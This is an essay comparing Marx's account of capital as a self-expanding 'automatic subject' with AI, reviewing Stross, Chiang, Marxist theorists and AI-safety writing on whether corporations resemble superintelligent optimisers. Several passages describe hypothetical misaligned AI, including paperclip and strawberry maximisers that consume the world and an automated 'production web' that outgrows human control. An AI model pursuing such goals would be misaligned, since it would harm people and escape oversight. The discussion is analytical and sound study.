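# Capital as an artificial intelligence: Marx's "automatic subject" and the comparison of corporations with AI

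## What did Marx mean by capital as an "automatic subject" and the factory as a "mechanical monster"?

Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German critic of political economy, described capital in the first volume of *Capital* (1867) as value that grows by its own motion and uses people to do so. About 150 years later, some writers compared it to the dangerous machines discussed in artificial intelligence (AI) research. The novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs", and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that fears of superintelligence depict unrestrained capitalism. The comparison uses several terms from AI research. An optimiser is any process, conscious or not, that pushes the world towards a measurable target. It is misaligned if its goal differs from what its makers, or the people it affects, want. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal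 is to make paperclips, so it turns everything it can reach into them. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Marx did not use these terms, so the comparison depends on what he meant by "automatic subject" and "mechanical monster".

### Buying in order to sell

In *The General Formula for Capital*, the fourth chapter of the volume, Marx starts from two ways of trading. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, commodity to money to commodity, and the process ends once the peasant has the clothes. A merchant buys cotton in order to sell it again, which Marx writes as M–C–M. Unlike the peasant, who has spent his money, the merchant has only advanced it, "with the sly intention of getting it back again".

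The merchant's circuit makes sense only if more money comes out than went in. It begins and ends with money, and while corn differs from clothes in kind, one sum of money differs from another only in amount. Nobody would risk £100 in the market just to get £100 back. In Marx's example, the merchant buys 2,000 lbs of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. The full formula is therefore M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM. Marx calls the increment ΔM, here £10, surplus value. Capital, in his usage, is value going through this movement, so a chest of coins or a warehouse of cotton is not capital by itself.

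Selling corn to buy clothes has a natural limit, since a person needs only so many clothes, but M–C–M′ has no equivalent stopping point. The £110 is a limited sum just as the £100 was, so whoever had a reason to enlarge the first has the same reason to enlarge the second. If the owner spends the money, it is no longer capital, and if he hoards it, it does not grow. He therefore puts it back into circulation, and at the same rate of gain it becomes £121, then about £133. Marx concludes that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits". This is the closest the chapter comes to describing an optimiser, because the target is a quantity and no amount of it counts as enough.

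Marx introduces people only after he has described the circuit of capital. The owner of money becomes a capitalist when he adopts the purpose of the circuit, the expansion of value, as his personal aim. He is then "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". Marx therefore derives the capitalist's motive from the circuit, whereas a moralist would start with the motive.

In *An Introduction to the Three Volumes of Karl Marx's Capital*, the German political scientist Michael Heinrich argues that competition, rather than greed, makes people act as capital requires. A factory owner who takes his profits home and never modernises will soon be bankrupt, whatever his temperament. A salaried manager with a few shares personifies capital as well as the founder of a business dynasty does. Heinrich grants that an owner of money may pursue other goals, but says that he then no longer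 acts purely as a capitalist. That concession makes the claim partly true by definition. The empirical part is that competition forces owners to reinvest.

### The phrase in German and in English

The words "automatic subject" come a little further on in the same chapter, and readers of the first English translation, by Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling (1887), never saw them. There, value passes from money to commodity and back without getting lost, and "thus assumes an automatically active character". The German is stronger. Marx, in *Der Produktionsprozeß des Kapitals* (1928), a Berlin printing of the volume, has value turn into "ein automatisches Subjekt". Moore and Aveling avoided the noun twice more in the next few lines, and later English brings it back:

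| German | English of 1887 | Later English, as Heinrich quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| automatisches Subjekt | automatically active character | automatic subject |
| das Subjekt eines Prozesses | the active factor in a process | the subject of a process |
| das übergreifende Subjekt | the active factor | the dominant subject |
| sich selbst bewegende Substanz | independent substance, endowed with a motion of its own | self-moving substance |

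The Victorian translators toned Marx down in places, leaving out his description of value as a subject, but they kept the idea that value moves itself. They translated *Selbstverwertung*, value's increase of itself, as "automatic expansion", and described value as expanding "spontaneously".

How much was lost with it depends on what *Subjekt* meant, and the word is ambiguous in German too. It can mean a thinking self, the grammatical subject of a sentence, or whatever underlies a change and persists through it. The 1928 printing includes explanations in square brackets for ordinary readers. They describe the automatic subject as a being with its own motion ("ein Wesen mit eigener Bewegung") and the subject of the process as its bearer ("der Träger"), with no mention of a mind in either case.

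### The monster in the factory

Eleven chapters later, in *Machinery and Modern Industry*, Marx describes the machinery in which self-moving capital takes physical form. He divides any developed machine into three parts. A motor, such as a steam engine or a water-wheel, supplies the force. A transmitting mechanism of shafts, belts and gears carries, regulates and distributes that force. The working machine does to the material what a craftsman's tool once did. Marx dates the industrial revolution from the working machine rather than from steam, because the working machine removed a limit set by the worker's body. Very few spinners could manage two threads at once, whereas the spinning jenny worked with 12 to 18 spindles from the start.

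One engine can drive many such machines, and an owner can arrange different machines in a chain so that each feeds the next. When the chain carries out every movement the material requires and people only attend to it, Marx calls it an automatic system. His examples of what "automatic" meant in the 1860s are small, such as a device that stops a drawing frame whenever the strand of cotton breaks. At the most developed stage, a central automaton drives the whole system. Marx calls this "a mechanical monster whose body fills whole factories", with a "demon power" that breaks out in the whirl of its working organs.

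Factory workers have to follow the pace of the machine, whereas a craftsman sets the pace of his own tools. Marx describes the factory as a lifeless mechanism and the worker as "its mere living appendage". He had already said that under capitalism generally the instruments of labour employ the worker, rather than the other way round, and he argues that in the factory this inversion becomes a technical fact that anyone can see.

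Section 3B of the chapter, on the lengthening of the working day, contains the sentence closest to modern talk of AI. Marx writes that machinery would run for ever were it not for "the weak bodies and the strong wills of its human attendants". He says the automaton strives to minimise that resistance, and can strive because it has intelligence and will "in the person of the capitalist". It has them, he adds, "because it is capital". The wish to keep the steam engine running therefore belongs to its owner, whose position gives him that aim. Without him the automaton would have no intelligence, whereas a superintelligence would do its own thinking.

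In Section 4, Marx makes the same point by criticising Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist and an enthusiast for the factory system. Ure had described the automatic factory both as workers of many kinds tending a system of machines with "assiduous skill" and as "a vast automaton" made up of mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to a self-regulating force. He seems to have treated these descriptions as equivalent. Marx replies that they are far from identical, because the workers are the subject in the first and the automaton is the subject in the second. He says the first fits any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fits only "its use by capital". The same looms and steam power could go with either description, so the social arrangement around the machine makes it the subject.

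### How literally to take "subject"

Moishe Postone, a historian and social theorist at the University of Chicago, took the word "subject" in its full philosophical sense. In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), he criticized an older Marxism that gave the working class the leading role in history. A review on the blog carlcassegard (2014) explains that he singled out the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, for whom the proletariat was the Subject of history and could grasp society as a whole. Postone argued that capitalism does contain a historical Subject of the kind Hegel described, but that this Subject is capital. Jackson traces this reading to Marx's phrase about a self-moving substance, and notes that it makes workers' struggle part of what keeps the capital relation going rather than a challenge to it.

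Critics objected to this consequence. Blunden (2005) quotes Postone's hope of abolishing "the self-grounding, self-moving Subject (capital)" so that people could become the subjects of their own practices. He asks who would abolish capital if it is the only subject, and calls the result "the basis for a religion, not a social revolution". Michael Lebowitz, whom Jackson sets against Postone, attributes the problem to "a critical silence" in *Capital* that lets capital appear to be the only subject.

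Hans-Georg Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, also defends the strong wording, on philosophical grounds. He insists that Marx chose the words "substance" and "subject" deliberately, and not as metaphor or irony. Both come from the preface to Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, where Hegel says that the true must be grasped as subject as much as substance. In this tradition, a substance is its own cause. Bensch argues that capital fits this definition because it is nothing but accumulated surplus value, and surplus value presupposes capital, so capital is both the result and the starting condition. For Hegel, a subject keeps itself in existence by reaching out to something else and consuming it, and capital consumes useful things. The purpose of production therefore becomes maintaining capital, which can maintain itself only by growing. Bensch's example is a semiconductor production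 line, a form of wealth that no person could consume. None of this requires capital to be conscious, and an AI researcher could accept most of it as a description of an optimiser.

Heinrich reads "automatic subject" more soberly, as a paradox, because an automaton is lifeless, yet this one determines the whole process. He accepts that capitalists carry out a logic they did not choose, but he writes that value only *seems* to breed value, an illusion he compares to the banks' slogan "let your money work for you". Merchants who cheat one another only move value around, so a gain for capital as a whole has to come from outside buying and selling. Marx finds its source in labour-power, the capacity to work, which an employer buys at its cost of upkeep and which produces more than that cost when he uses it. Employers can buy labour-power only where there are people who are legally free and own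 nothing else to live on.

Marx's own qualifiers favour Heinrich on this point. Marx writes that value has acquired "the occult quality" of adding value to itself, and that it lays golden eggs. Philosophers since the seventeenth century had used "occult quality" to disparage explanations that only rename the thing to be explained. Marx knew that literature well, so it is hard to believe he meant the phrase as praise. The chapter ends by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it appears "prima facie" in circulation. The German word is *unmittelbar* (immediately), which writers schooled in Hegel usually use to warn that an explanation is still to come. The next chapter sets out the contradictions in the formula.

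But Marx hedges only about where the extra £10 comes from. He says without hedging that the circuit gives the capitalist his aim, and he returns to this claim in the factory chapter, which deals with production, when he calls the automaton the subject under capital's use of machinery. The reading that fits both chapters is that capital does direct, in the sense that competition weeds out owners who pursue other aims, while people do all the producing and thinking. These passages are not enough to support Postone's stronger idea of capital as Subject. In *Too much production*, a review of Postone's book, Heinrich (2015) complains that the book builds its concept of capital from production alone and leaves out money and credit. That omission is awkward for anyone relying on a passage about the circulation of money.

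### Twenty-four workers and two

If people do all the producing, replacing them with machines creates a problem for the owner, which Marx illustrates with numbers. On his theory, a machine gradually passes its own cost on to the product and adds nothing more. Surplus value comes only from surplus labour, the hours people work after they have covered their wages. If 24 workers each give one surplus hour in a 12-hour day, together they give 24 surplus hours. If machinery then replaces all but two of them, the remaining two work only 24 hours in total, so they could match the old surplus only by working the whole day for nothing.

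The two workers have to eat, so they cannot work all their hours unpaid. Suppose machinery has made food and clothing so cheap that six hours' work now covers a day's wages. Each of the two then gives six surplus hours, where each of the 24 gave one, and the ratio of surplus to paid labour rises from 1:11 to 1:1. But the total surplus is only 12 hours, half of what it was. Marx calls this a contradiction built into the use of machinery for profit, because what raises the surplus from each worker also reduces the number of workers.

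Individual owners do not see it this way. The first to install the machine sells at the old price with lower costs, and makes exceptional profits until his rivals copy him and the price falls. After that, Marx says, the contradiction drives the capitalist to lengthen the working day "without his being conscious of the fact". When Parliament limited hours, owners ran the machines faster. The mule spindle turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 in 1862. The example assumes a fixed amount of capital, and an owner who expands can hire again elsewhere. Still, if the theory is right, capital depends on the labour it keeps expelling, and an economy that no longer needed people would produce no surplus value.

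Most economists reject the theory. The standard objection, which the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk pressed in the 1890s, is that prices are not proportional to the labour in goods. Suppose two firms each spend £100 a year. One uses up £80 of machinery and pays £20 in wages, and the other uses up £20 and pays £80. If every pound of wages brings a pound of surplus value, the first firm's goods are worth £120 and the second's £180. But investors would leave a business that earned 20 per cent for one that earned 80, and this competition tends to even out returns. With equal profits, both firms' goods sell for £150, and neither price matches the labour in them. Marx knew this and tried to convert values into prices in the third volume of *Capital*. Critics answer that if costs, demand and competition determine prices, labour values explain nothing, and there is no reason left to call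 labour the sole source of profit.

Bensch replies that value was never meant as a way of calculating prices. He agrees that actual prices cannot be worked back into values, but argues that without a concept of value there would be no concept of price. Heinrich concedes more. He regards Marx's attempt at the numerical conversion as a remnant of the older economics that Marx was trying to leave behind, and holds that labour counts as value only through money, when the product sells. Either reply protects the theory from the two-firm example but weakens the argument about the 24 workers and the two. If nobody can convert hours of labour into money, a sum in hours cannot show that a firm with two workers, or an economy with none, must run short of profit. The objection does not affect M–C–M′, because £100 goes out and £110 comes back whatever one believes about the source of the £10.

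Marx did not conclude from this that machines were the enemy, although many workers had. Among the cases he collects is an Italian abbé's report that the mayor of Danzig, fearing the effect of a new ribbon-loom on employment, had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Hamburg burnt the same loom in public. In England, people who had lost their work to a wool-shearing machine set fire to it in 1758, and the Luddites broke power-looms in the early nineteenth century. Marx writes that it took "both time and experience" before workers learnt to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital" and to attack the way owners used it.

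## What do Stross, Chiang and later Marxists claim about corporations, capital and AI?

In December 2017 two science fiction writers made a similar comparison between AI and the companies that build it. Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) appeared on BuzzFeed News on 18 December. Stross's *Dude, you broke the future!* (2017) was a keynote speech later that month at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Neither mentions Marx, though Chiang comes closest by using a saying popularised by the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. In the comments under the published speech, Stross wrote that he was halfway through his draft when he found Chiang's essay, and that he had been writing on the theme since 2010.

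Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made an earlier version of the comparison in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he wrote that a person who serves as a cog in an organisation really is part of a machine. In 2012, the American computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued that corporations are intelligent artificial creatures that already share the planet with people.

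### Stross and the slow AI

Stross has written novels about the singularity, the supposed moment when self-improving AI changes the world beyond prediction, but he begins by ruling it out. He calls transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to it, "a warmed-over Christian heresy", because its story needs a miracle at several points. In 2017 he saw little sign of human-like, self-directed AI and thought almost nobody wanted it. He thought engineers were making self-optimising tools that resembled human intelligence about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

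He then says that AI arrived "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844", by which he means the corporation. In 1844 the British Joint Stock Companies Act let anyone register a company, for a fee, as a separate legal person. He does not explain 1553, but he probably has in mind one of the first English joint-stock companies, which sent ships towards Russia that year. He also quotes an eighteenth-century legal writer, Stewart Kyd, who defined a corporation as many individuals united in one body that outlives them and can own property, make contracts and sue. A corporation replaces its staff, even its chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells. These features make it artificial and a legal person but not intelligent, and a university or a charity would fit Kyd's definition just as well. The case for calling a corporation an AI depends on its pursuing a goal.

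Stross is least consistent about what that goal is. In reply to Elon Musk's public warnings about runaway AI, he says that Musk's own companies are maximisers: Tesla maximises batteries, SpaceX payload in orbit, and Solar City solar panels. He says all three have an architecture designed to maximise the return to shareholders, but a few sentences later he says the goal all companies share is revenue. He borrows the idea of instrumental convergence, a term from AI safety for the tendency of agents with different final goals to need the same means. A brewery and a life insurer have different overt goals, but both need money as mammals need to breathe, because without it they will go bust or fall to a bigger rival.

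Revenue and shareholder return are different targets. Revenue is everything customers pay, while the return is what the owners gain after costs, and only the return corresponds to Marx's ΔM. Uber, which Stross discusses later in the talk, subsidised its drivers to put competitors out of business, so for a time it gave up profit for growth. The breathing comparison is also a problem, because paperclips are the maximiser's final goal, but an animal that breathes in order to live has no reason to breathe as much as possible. Marx uses the circuit M–C–M′ to explain why the money is never enough, and Stross offers no alternative explanation. In his recap, he grants that existing corporations have several agendas: the overt goal, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

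Stross's longest example is the car. Mass motoring needs petrol stations, roads, oil from under other people's land, laws against jaywalking and suburbs that suit drivers. Companies lobby for these things, or pay bribes when they can get away with it. Stross calls the car industry, together with oil, road-building and accident insurance, a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem", though he does not think the car industry alone is a pure paperclip maximiser. This ecosystem kills about 1.25 million people a year in road accidents as a side effect of selling cars. The example is apt because nobody intends the deaths. But the agent here is a group of industries that nobody runs, rather than a legal person with a board of directors, which makes it closer to Marx's capital than to a company on the 1844 register.

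Stross credits regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, and calls it the usual tool for stopping such maximisers from doing harm. He thinks it fails through capture, when an industry gains control of its regulator, often because only insiders understand the technology. His example is Ajit Pai, a former Verizon lawyer who headed the US Federal Communications Commission when it voted to drop its net neutrality rules. He thinks regulation also fails by arriving too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways of tracking visitors, and Uber had been running for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.

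In the last third of the talk he uses this history to forecast what software will do. The mistake, as he sees it, was the decision in about 1995 to pay for the web with advertising. Attention is scarce, since a week has only 168 hours, so advertisers had to find out what each person would look at. Platforms then tuned their content to hold the eye, and threats and outrage do that at least as well as pleasant things. From there Stross predicts four products:

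- propaganda aimed at individual voters
- fake video made by neural networks
- apps that use deep learning to become more addictive
- apps that find people from a hated group nearby and reward users for attacking them

Stross extends the term "paperclip maximiser" from the firm to its software, because the software pursues the firm's target. He predicted convincing fake video within a decade, and it arrived in that time. His last prediction, an app that gets its users to attack people, is the weakest, and one reader asked in the comments what corporation would want that. Stross first says the app would target whoever its developer hates, then says the developer is only a paperclip maximiser. These claims conflict, because a developer that pursues only revenue would not choose targets out of hatred. He offers no remedy and describes the talk as a polemic meant to start a discussion.

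### Chiang and the missing insight

Chiang also starts from Musk, who had told American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Musk gave the example of an AI built to pick strawberries, which redesigns itself to pick more of them and, without any malice, ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says technology start-ups already pursue their goals with that kind of focus and destroy every competitor on the way. He points out that a superintelligence could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else can follow, but Silicon Valley imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism" instead.

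Chiang says the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight. Psychologists use the word for a mentally ill person's ability to recognise the illness, but Chiang uses it more broadly, for stepping back and asking whether what one is doing is a good idea. He used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human and yet be unable to do this. Then he realised that corporations are machines with the same defect. He grants that the people who run them presumably have insight, but says capitalism does not reward them for using it and requires them to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Marx says much the same when he calls the capitalist personified capital. Chiang adds that because corporations lack insight, government has to oversee them from outside, which it had barely done for the internet.

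Chiang then argues that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves, and so they have made "a devil in their own image". He rejects the more cynical explanation that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from their trade in personal data, because Mark Zuckerberg would have had the most to gain from that and was complacent about AI. His evidence for projection is the conduct of the companies. Facebook's motto was "Move fast and break things", and Uber steered people with bad credit into car loans and took the payments out of their earnings. This shows that the founders resemble the imaginary AI, but not that one produced the other. The paperclip maximiser came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had no start-up whose conduct he could have projected onto it. The blogger Scott Alexander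 replied to Chiang a month later, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), by mocking the search for correspondences between unlike things.

Chiang's remedy is for companies to wake up, as a person does when friends point out that a pursuit has gone too far. He wants them to see that market share is no reason to ignore everything else, and he says they need not abandon capitalism. This remedy is hard to reconcile with his diagnosis, because if the market does not reward insight, a company that gains it will lose business to competitors without it.

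*Ted Chiang* (2022), from The Ezra Klein Show, abridges a March 2021 podcast interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Chiang what lay behind the worry that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would worry much less about any new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He said that technology is not essentially about putting people out of work, and that capitalism cuts costs by laying them off. Marx says the machine-breakers took a long time to learn this distinction. But Klein had asked about extinction, and a welfare state that protects people from the effects of unemployment would not protect them from the strawberry-picking AI.

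Chiang made a better argument in a 2023 New Yorker essay comparing AI to McKinsey, the management consultancy. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), on Schneier on Security, quotes the central passage. Chiang imagines an AI that is entirely obedient and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. It could still do as much harm as McKinsey, because of what companies would ask it to do. Building an AI that gives only socially beneficial advice would not help, since most companies would buy the one that puts shareholder value first. Heinrich makes a similar point about the factory owner who never modernises. Chiang's argument rules out the remedy of 2017. The danger is also different, because the AI consultant is perfectly aligned with its client and misaligned with everybody else, whereas the strawberry-picker has a goal its makers never wanted.

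### How their doubts about AI have aged

Both men made the argument about corporations while holding a low opinion of AI's prospects. In 2017 Chiang was unimpressed by AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself in days to play Go better than anyone, and wrote that a robot able to walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. In March 2021 he told Klein that software was "simpler than an amoeba" and would have to get past the ant, the mouse and the dog. Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang also argued that month that programs were unlikely to keep designing better versions of themselves without end.

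Four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. At least in ability, software skipped the ant and mouse stages of Chiang's ladder, though the ladder was partly about consciousness, which nobody can measure. Stross's remark that almost nobody wanted self-directed AI has held up less well, because the leading companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

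None of this affects what they say about corporations, whose incentives do not depend on how clever software is. It does weaken Chiang's further claim that the fear of superintelligence reflects no real threat, since he based that claim partly on the example of the eggs.

### Marxists who bring in AI

Marxists often treat AI as one more machine that replaces workers, as Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does. A few identify capital itself with AI, including the Sri Lankan writer Indrajit Samarajiva in indi.ca's *How Marx's Capital Is About AI*, apparently from 2021. He takes Marx's biological language literally, describing capital as a life form and an AI that already exists, and Marx as its "xenobiologist" rather than an economist. Among his evidence is a sentence about products of the human brain that appear "endowed with a life of their own". In *Capital*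 that sentence describes religion, in which people take gods of their own making for independent beings. Marx says commodities mislead people in the same way, and calls this fetishism. Samarajiva therefore presents as Marx's discovery something that Marx described as an illusion. Marx's passages on the automatic subject would have supported his argument better.

Steinhoff's doctoral thesis at Western University in Canada, *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour* (2019), reaches a similar conclusion by studying the AI industry. Michael Hardt, Antonio Negri and others had argued that networked knowledge workers were escaping capital's control. Steinhoff interviewed workers and managers in AI companies and concluded that employers still controlled the work and were automating it. He was struck by AutoML, software that automates parts of building machine-learning models. Earlier automation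 generally required someone to study a worker's skill and write it down as rules. Machine learning can skip that step, and AutoML applies machine learning to the making of AI itself. Steinhoff suggests that capital might become independent of labour in this way.

Steinhoff draws his theory from two writers who had already made this claim. Nick Land, a British philosopher, argued from the 1990s that capital is a kind of software that has so far run on people and is moving to machines. He later wrote of the "teleological identity" of capitalism and AI, meaning that they tend towards the same end. Steinhoff makes clear his disdain for Land's later far-right writing. Primož Krašovec wrote in 2018 of capital's "real autonomy". He calls it autonomy because competition drives firms to upgrade their technology regardless of what people need or intend, and real because he thinks this is how capital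 works, not a fetishistic illusion.

This runs into the problem of the 24 workers and the two, in the extreme case where no workers are left. Steinhoff developed an answer with Dyer-Witheford and Kjøsen in their book *Inhuman Power*. A slave-owner buys a person as he would buy a machine or an ox, so a human being can occupy the economic position of equipment. Perhaps, then, a sufficiently advanced machine could occupy the position of a worker and yield surplus value. Steinhoff admits that this means giving up the idea that labour is exclusively human. Clever machines would also not be enough, because Marx's worker sells his own labour-power, and a machine that belongs to a company has nothing to sell. The evidence for the trend is thin too. Steinhoff had a small sample of interviews and one new technique, and he says that nobody knows how widely the technique will spread.

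Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, denies that automation is ever autonomous. His lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025, revised March 2026) contrasts two Marxist explanations of why machines take the form they do. In value theories, capital steers technology from outside by selecting whatever raises surplus value. Andreas Malm, for example, argues that British mills changed from water to steam because steam let owners move to the towns and impose clock discipline, not because it was cheaper. In labour theories, a machine's design comes from how workers have already divided up a task. For example, Charles Babbage based his Difference Engine, a forerunner of the computer, on a method that the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had used to divide the calculation of logarithm tables among human clerks.

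Capital looks most like an optimiser in the first explanation, where it chooses among the available machines. In the second, the machine's intelligence is copied from what people worked out together. Pasquinelli wants to combine the two, and he thinks current AI models imitate a whole society's division of labour, which they extract from its data. In an earlier article, *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, he warned against arguing by analogy. Money may influence how people think, he wrote, but it is "a shallow inference" to say that thought has the structure of money. The same caution applies to likening capital to a learning algorithm on the grounds that both run in loops.

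Pasquinelli does not always follow his own advice. He argues that AI depends on living labour by pointing to model collapse, the loss of quality when models are trained on text generated by other models. He says this collapse is already harming language models, and he compares it to Marx's falling rate of profit. But models kept improving through 2026, so his claim that AI depends on living labour needs better evidence.

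Land and Krašovec treat capital as the agent, as Marx did, while Stross and Chiang mostly treat the single company as the agent. That choice affects what each of them thinks would have to change:

| | What the agent is | What it pursues | What enforces the goal | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | Capital, acting through capitalists | Surplus value, without limit | Competition | An end to capital's employment of workers and machines |
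| Stross | The corporation, sometimes a group of industries | Its overt goal, plus revenue or shareholder return | Bankruptcy and takeover | Regulation that works, though he has no design for it |
| Chiang | The corporation and the people who run it | Market share in 2017, shareholder value in 2023 | A market that does not reward insight | Regulation and corporate insight (2017), a strong welfare state (2021) |

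## How closely does a corporation resemble the AI that safety researchers fear?

Stross and Chiang treat the company as an agent with a goal. Safety researchers mostly accept that as a rough description, but they doubt that such an agent can do what a superintelligence could. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an unsigned and undated page from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, compares the two property by property. A corporation has most human abilities because it consists of people. It can plan across many fields and model people well enough to deceive them. According to Arbital, it greatly exceeds a single person only at work that many people can do in parallel.

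### Work that many people can share

Designing an airliner is work of this kind. Boeing can give the wing to one team and the landing gear to another, and no single engineer could design an aircraft as good as the result. Board games are different. Arbital describes a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, when the best players were still human. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not play much better than that person, so the world champion would beat it. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a 1999 chess game against the rest of the world, whose players voted on each move over the internet.

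Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explains this limit with a toy model. In it, the quality of one person's idea for a strategy follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A firm asks a number of people for one idea each and keeps the best.

| People asked | Best idea, in standard deviations above the mean (average) | Quality of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
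| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 7 billion | 6.4 | 228 |

Going from 100 people to 10,000 multiplies the wage bill by a hundred but improves the best idea by only 27 points, because the firm is still drawing from the same distribution, in which very good ideas quickly become rare. (Miles reads out smaller gains, which fit a standard deviation of about 10, but the pattern is the same.) A more able thinker would draw from a better distribution. If its ordinary ideas were worth 180, each one would be slightly better than the best idea from the firm of 10,000.

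Miles thinks even this model overstates what firms can do. People tend to have the same ideas, so 10,000 employees do not produce 10,000 independent ideas. Somebody also has to recognise the best one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts thought was a mistake, but it helped the program win the game. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the managers would almost certainly have rejected it. Firms can sometimes test ideas instead, but building a rocket to see whether it explodes is expensive, and judging it from the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing it. However many people a firm employs, the judgement of those in charge therefore limits how good its strategy can be.

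The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does but much faster, a collective one combines many lesser minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any person can. The introductory site AISafety.info places corporations closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing organisation. The site illustrates the quality that corporations lack with the claim that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Nobody can test this claim, but Miles's model makes it plausible.

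### Speed, copies and self-improvement

Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, the time one piece of work takes to pass through it. A disk sent by post carries a lot of data but takes days to arrive, and he thinks a corporation is similar. It can add up a long list of numbers quickly by dividing them among its staff, but when each step of a task depends on the one before, extra staff help little and the firm can go no faster than the people doing the work. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why corporations can be controlled, because even governments can sometimes keep up with them. Stross's examples of late regulation suggest that governments already struggle to do so.

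A company expands by hiring people, who must communicate in words and have their own interests. As Arbital's paperclip maximiser acquired computers, it could run more copies of itself, which would cooperate perfectly, or build one larger mind. It could also rewrite its own algorithms and use each improvement to find the next. A company cannot redesign its employees' brains, and Arbital adds that few companies try the improvements open to them. Hardly any, for example, run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. This somewhat understates the efforts of firms, which spend heavily on research and copy each other's methods, though they improve only as fast as people can learn.

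### The people inside and the rivals outside

Some companies have behaved terribly towards outsiders. Arbital names the tobacco industry, but even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Employees also have personal reasons to hold back. A company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would risk prison. A company also operates among other companies, governments and trading partners that think as fast as it does and are at least as clever. A paperclip maximiser with a long enough lead would have no reason to bargain with them.

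Objections from people inside a company are most effective against harm that somebody there can see and would have to carry out. They are much less effective against harm that nobody has to decide on, such as the road deaths in Stross's example of the car industry. Such objections are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a corporation would exterminate humanity on purpose, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would do great damage as a side effect.

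### Whether firms maximise anything

Employees who protect themselves at the company's expense also make it doubtful that a company has a single goal. Arbital points out that an executive may pass up profit for fear of personal liability, and that some companies act as if their managers were lazy. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on nanotechnology and AI, argues that a firm could maximise its share price perfectly, as firms are supposed to, and still be misaligned with its shareholders. A company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live, and somebody with shares in two competitors loses money on one when the other destroys it.

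Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, offered a reply to doubts about what managers want. He argued that "maximise profit" cannot guide a decision when nobody knows how each option will turn out, and that economists can do without it. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where cars will still be running. In the same way, firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. Alchian added that survivors need only do better than their actual competitors, so they may still fall short of the highest possible profit.

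Later economists tested the stronger claim that competition leaves only firms that maximise profit. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that this holds in some models. If prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology, the maximisers have the most earnings to reinvest and come to dominate. The claim fails in a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which profits depend partly on luck. In that model, a firm that maximises what its owners can expect to receive pays out money above a certain reserve. Suppose the reserve is £1 million and a bad year costs £200,000. Five bad years in a row will bankrupt the firm, and given enough time such a run is almost certain. A firm that keeps more of its earnings is more likely to survive.

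In that model, competition favours firms that accumulate money over firms that do the most for their owners. This is closer to Marx's capitalist, who puts his gains back into circulation, than to Stross's idea of a company built to reward shareholders. It also places the goal in the competition between companies rather than in the company itself. In 2021 Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a future "production web" of automated companies, driven by competitive pressure to produce, that trade with one another until they need nothing from anybody else. A critic asked how the aim of benefiting shareholders could disappear if every machine involved had it. Drexler made his remark about share value in reply, because he doubts that firms have that aim even now.

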